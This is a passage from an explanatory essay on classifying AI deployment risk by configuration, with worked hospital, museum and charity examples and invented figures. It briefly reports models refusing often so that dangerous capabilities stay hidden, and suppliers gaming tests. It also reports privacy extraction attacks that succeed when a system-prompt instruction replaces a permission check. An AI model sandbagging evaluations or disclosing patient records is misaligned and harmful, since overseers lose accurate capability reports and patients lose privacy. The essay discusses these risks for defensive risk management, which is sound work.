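| Capability tiers | A model, sometimes with its safeguards | Potential for mass harm | Ordinary errors, unequal treatment, leaked records |
| NIST profiles and overlays | An organisation's practices | Tolerances, responsibilities, controls | A class that others can compare |
| Deployment types | A kind of use | Private data, tools, authority to act | Differences between two systems of the same kind |
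| AILuminate grades | A model or system on fixed prompts | Violating responses in 12 categories | Bias, long conversations, its own records |

### The procedure

The following procedure combines a deployment description with measured rates and limits that the organisation sets for itself.

1. **Fix the use and the people affected.** Include people who never touch the system, such as patients. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe a deployment by its model, prompts, data sources, tools, authority and human oversight, which makes a good checklist.
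2. **Take the measured risk profile of that configuration.** For each risk, use the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence. A small test then can't make a system look safer than a large one would.
3. **Add severity and the number of people exposed.** Multiply the rate by the number of occasions in a month on which the harm could occur, and by the share of cases that human review would miss.
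4. **Mark the unknowns.** If a fact is missing, use the worst realistic answer and label the class "unknown", so that readers can see that a document might change it.
5. **Assign a class to each risk** from limits agreed before testing.
6. **Let the worst class govern the configuration.**
7. **List the changes that would reopen the decision.**

Separate classes also keep the side effects of a repair visible. About a third of the significant side effects that Meng and colleagues found were improvements, so Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) goes too far in stating that training to improve one dimension, such as fairness or privacy, consistently degraded others. An overall class would hide both the improvements and the degradations.

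The limits below are invented. A real organisation would settle its own with clinicians, lawyers and representatives of the people affected.

| Expected cases a month | Low | Medium | High | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor harm, such as a wrong date | Under 100 | 100 to 9,999 | 10,000 or more | Not used |
| Serious harm, such as a delayed referral or a disclosed diagnosis | Under 0.1 | 0.1 to under 1 | 1 to under 20 | 20 or more |

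The table has no row for deaths or lasting injuries because no practical test could show that they are rare enough. If such an outcome is realistic, the class is at least High, and it is Unacceptable unless a separate safeguard would also have to fail for the harm to occur.

Each class must then determine how a configuration may be used. OpenAI removed the levels "low" and "medium" from its framework because they played no part in its work. In this scheme, a Low configuration can run with routine checks, and a Medium one also needs a named owner who reviews incidents. Only trained users may use a High one, and they must check its output before acting on it. An Unacceptable one may run only in a test copy with invented data. A class that stops deployment is not fully standard, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found plans for halting development in only eight of 12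 developers' policies.

### One base model, three configurations

Suppose three organisations use the same base model. A museum runs a public chatbot about medieval history. A hospital has fine-tuned the model on clinical notes and connected it to patient records to write summaries and suggest urgent follow-up. A medical charity wants to publish a version it found online that answers questions about medicines. The charity has compared weights to confirm that this version comes from the base model, but nobody has documented its training data.

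All the figures in this table are invented.

| Configuration and risk | Test result | Highest plausible rate | Occasions a month | Expected cases a month | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot: hallucination | 250 false answers in 5,000 | 5.5% | 100,000 answers | 5,500 minor | Medium |
| Chatbot: bias | 1 stereotyped answer in 6,000 | 0.079% | 100,000 answers | 79 minor | Low |
| Chatbot: privacy | 0 leaks in 3,000 attempts | 0.1% | 800 attempts | 0.8 serious | Medium |
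| Hospital: hallucination | 2 dangerous errors in 1,000 summaries | 0.63% | 10,000 summaries | 16 serious, after review | High |
| Hospital: bias | 12 of 1,000 pairs favour one group, 8 the other | 1.1% | 400 patients | 4.5 serious | High |
| Hospital: privacy | 0 leaks in 3,000 attempts | 0.1% | 600 requests | 0.6 serious | Medium |
| Download: hallucination | 2 dangerous answers in 1,000 | 0.63% | Unknown, perhaps 5,000 questions | 32 serious | Unacceptable |
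| Download: bias | 15 of 1,000 pairs favour one group, 5 the other | 1.7% | Unknown, perhaps 1,000 patients | 17 serious | High (unknown) |
| Download: privacy | 0 leaks in 3,000 attempts, training data undocumented | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unacceptable (unknown) |

The museum's chatbot is classed as Medium risk. It makes far more mistakes than the hospital's assistant, but they do little harm. Its privacy class depends on an estimate that visitors will ask for someone's personal details 800 times a month. If the true number is 2,000, the class rises to High, so the museum should count these requests once the chatbot is running.

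The hospital's assistant is High. For hallucination, the calculation is

10,000 × 0.0063 × 0.25 = 16

The last factor comes from a test in which clinicians found 160 of 200 planted errors, or 80%. The true share could plausibly be as low as 75%, so the hospital assumes that clinicians miss a quarter of errors. Regardless of this estimate, the class is at least High because a wrong dose could kill someone. It is not Unacceptable, because a clinician checks every summary against the record.

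The bias class is High even though the test did not find bias. A split of 12 to 8 could easily be due to chance, but 1,000 pairs are too few to rule out a gap of 1.1 percentage points, which would affect four or five of the 400 patients a month in the less favoured group. The hospital does not count clinicians' review as a safeguard here, because clinicians see one patient at a time. Testing about 9,000 pairs and finding no net difference would lower the bias class to Medium. This would take little work if a program compares the decisions, but the assistant would still be High overall because of hallucination.

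The charity's plan is Unacceptable for two reasons. Dangerous answers would reach people without any required check, and the weights may contain real patient records that the 3,000 extraction attempts missed. Once the charity publishes the weights, it can't recall the copies. If the uploader proves that the training data were invented, the privacy class could fall, but the hallucination class would not.

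This risk class applies to the plan to publish the model, and the same model could be placed in a lower-risk class if it were deployed differently. For example, a hospital might run it on a closed server, restrict it to staff entitled to see patient records, and have a pharmacist check each answer. The hospital would still have to test that configuration.

### Changing one component

The hospital's privacy result depends on software that checks an employee's permissions before each search. Suppose a supplier replaces this check with a search account that can open every file, and tells the model in the system prompt not to reveal other patients' details. The model's weights, the records and the staff stay the same.

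| | Permission check before the search | Shared account with an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts in the test | 0 of 3,000 | 300 of 3,000 |
| Highest plausible rate | 0.1% | 10.9% |
| Expected disclosures from 600 requests a month | 0.6 | 65 |
| Privacy class | Medium | Unacceptable |
| Class of the whole configuration | High | Unacceptable |

Restoring the check returns the assistant to High, the class now set by its hallucination and bias risks. More spending on privacy would not lower the class further, so the hospital should next work on the accuracy of the summaries.

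The hospital's list of events that reopen the assessment should therefore include any change to the search account, along with a new model version, further fine-tuning or a new tool. Under OpenAI's framework, the company similarly reopens an assessment when it enables fine-tuning, releases weights or adds significant features and the old report no longer fits. The hospital should also list events that involve no software change, such as a doubling in the number of monthly summaries, a fall in the share of errors that clinicians catch, or a confirmed leak.

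### Objections to classifying configurations

Only configurations in use or on standby need a class, which makes the work more manageable for a large organisation that may have hundreds of them. Developers already limit this kind of work. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards, because it can reuse those it has tested. Google DeepMind runs a lighter check after a post-training run to decide whether a version needs a full assessment, and a hospital can use its short check after each change for the same purpose.

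If a model is below OpenAI's High threshold, versions that OpenAI fine-tunes, distils or quantises from it ordinarily need no extra safety measures. This is sensible for a threshold about weapons, since a light modification seldom adds enough capability to cross it. The shortcut would not suit a hospital, because being below that threshold does not show how a modification affects refusals, bias or memorisation.

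False precision is a more serious problem. The hospital's estimate of 16 expected cases depends on two errors in a test and a guess about how many errors tired clinicians would catch. If reviewers caught 65% of errors instead of 75%, the estimate would be 22 and the class would be Unacceptable. Frontier developers have the same difficulty with their own thresholds. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out one of its thresholds required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

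The organisation should publish the counts beside the class, recalculate the class with less favourable assumptions, and treat it as borderline if it changes. More testing can then help settle the class, whereas making the classes vaguer would not improve the evidence. If the hospital tested 4,000 summaries and found eight dangerous errors, the measured rate would still be 0.2%, but the highest plausible rate would fall to 0.36% and the expected cases to nine. If 65% of errors were caught, the expected cases would be about 13, which is still within High.

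Organisations can also game the thresholds. With the shared account, the hospital could call its ten wards ten separate deployments. Each would then have an expected 6.5 disclosures a month and count as High, although the same 65 patients would be affected. Adding up the cases across all deployments of a configuration that one organisation controls prevents this. Barrett and colleagues list correlated failures among the factors that can make harm severe, and ten wards with the same fault are a small example.

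A supplier can also game the tests by training on known questions, which is why MLCommons keeps half its prompts private. Or a supplier can make a model refuse so often that its abilities stay hidden, so OpenAI measures dangerous capabilities on versions that almost never refuse. For a hospital, the most useful precaution may be to have someone other than the project's manager set the limits before anyone sees the results. None of these precautions would stop someone who controls the records and is determined to cheat.

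A system that exposes fewer people needs less testing. This eases some of the burden on small developers, who may fear that only large companies can afford such evidence. A clinic with 60 relevant requests a month, a tenth of the hospital's number, needs only 300 leak-free attempts to reach the same 0.6 expected disclosures. But each request could then carry a 1% risk instead of 0.1%, so the clinic's patients get weaker protection. An organisation that finds this unfair can also cap the risk per request, which requires more testing.

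Barrett and colleagues also propose a fair way to divide the work, in which each organisation takes on the tasks for which its information or capability is sufficient, or substantially better than that of others in the chain. The base model's developer can report extraction tests that a clinic couldn't run, while someone who fine-tunes a model at home can at least name the parent model and describe the data. Doing so takes an hour and would have left the charity with one fewer unknown.

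The strongest alternative to this procedure is to classify by use alone. That is quick, it can be done before the system is built, and a supplier can't improve its class by choosing easy tests. Use also matters a great deal in the procedure above. If the museum let its chatbot answer questions about medicines, and only one in a hundred of its 5,500 false answers a month were dangerous, the museum could expect 55 serious cases a month, even though the model's weights hadn't changed.

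Systems should therefore be sorted by use at first, and use should also determine how much testing they need. But use alone can't determine the final class. The hospital's two search designs have the same use, users and patients, yet one could disclose about a hundred times as many records as the other. A scheme that puts both in the same class gives the hospital no reason to choose the safer one.
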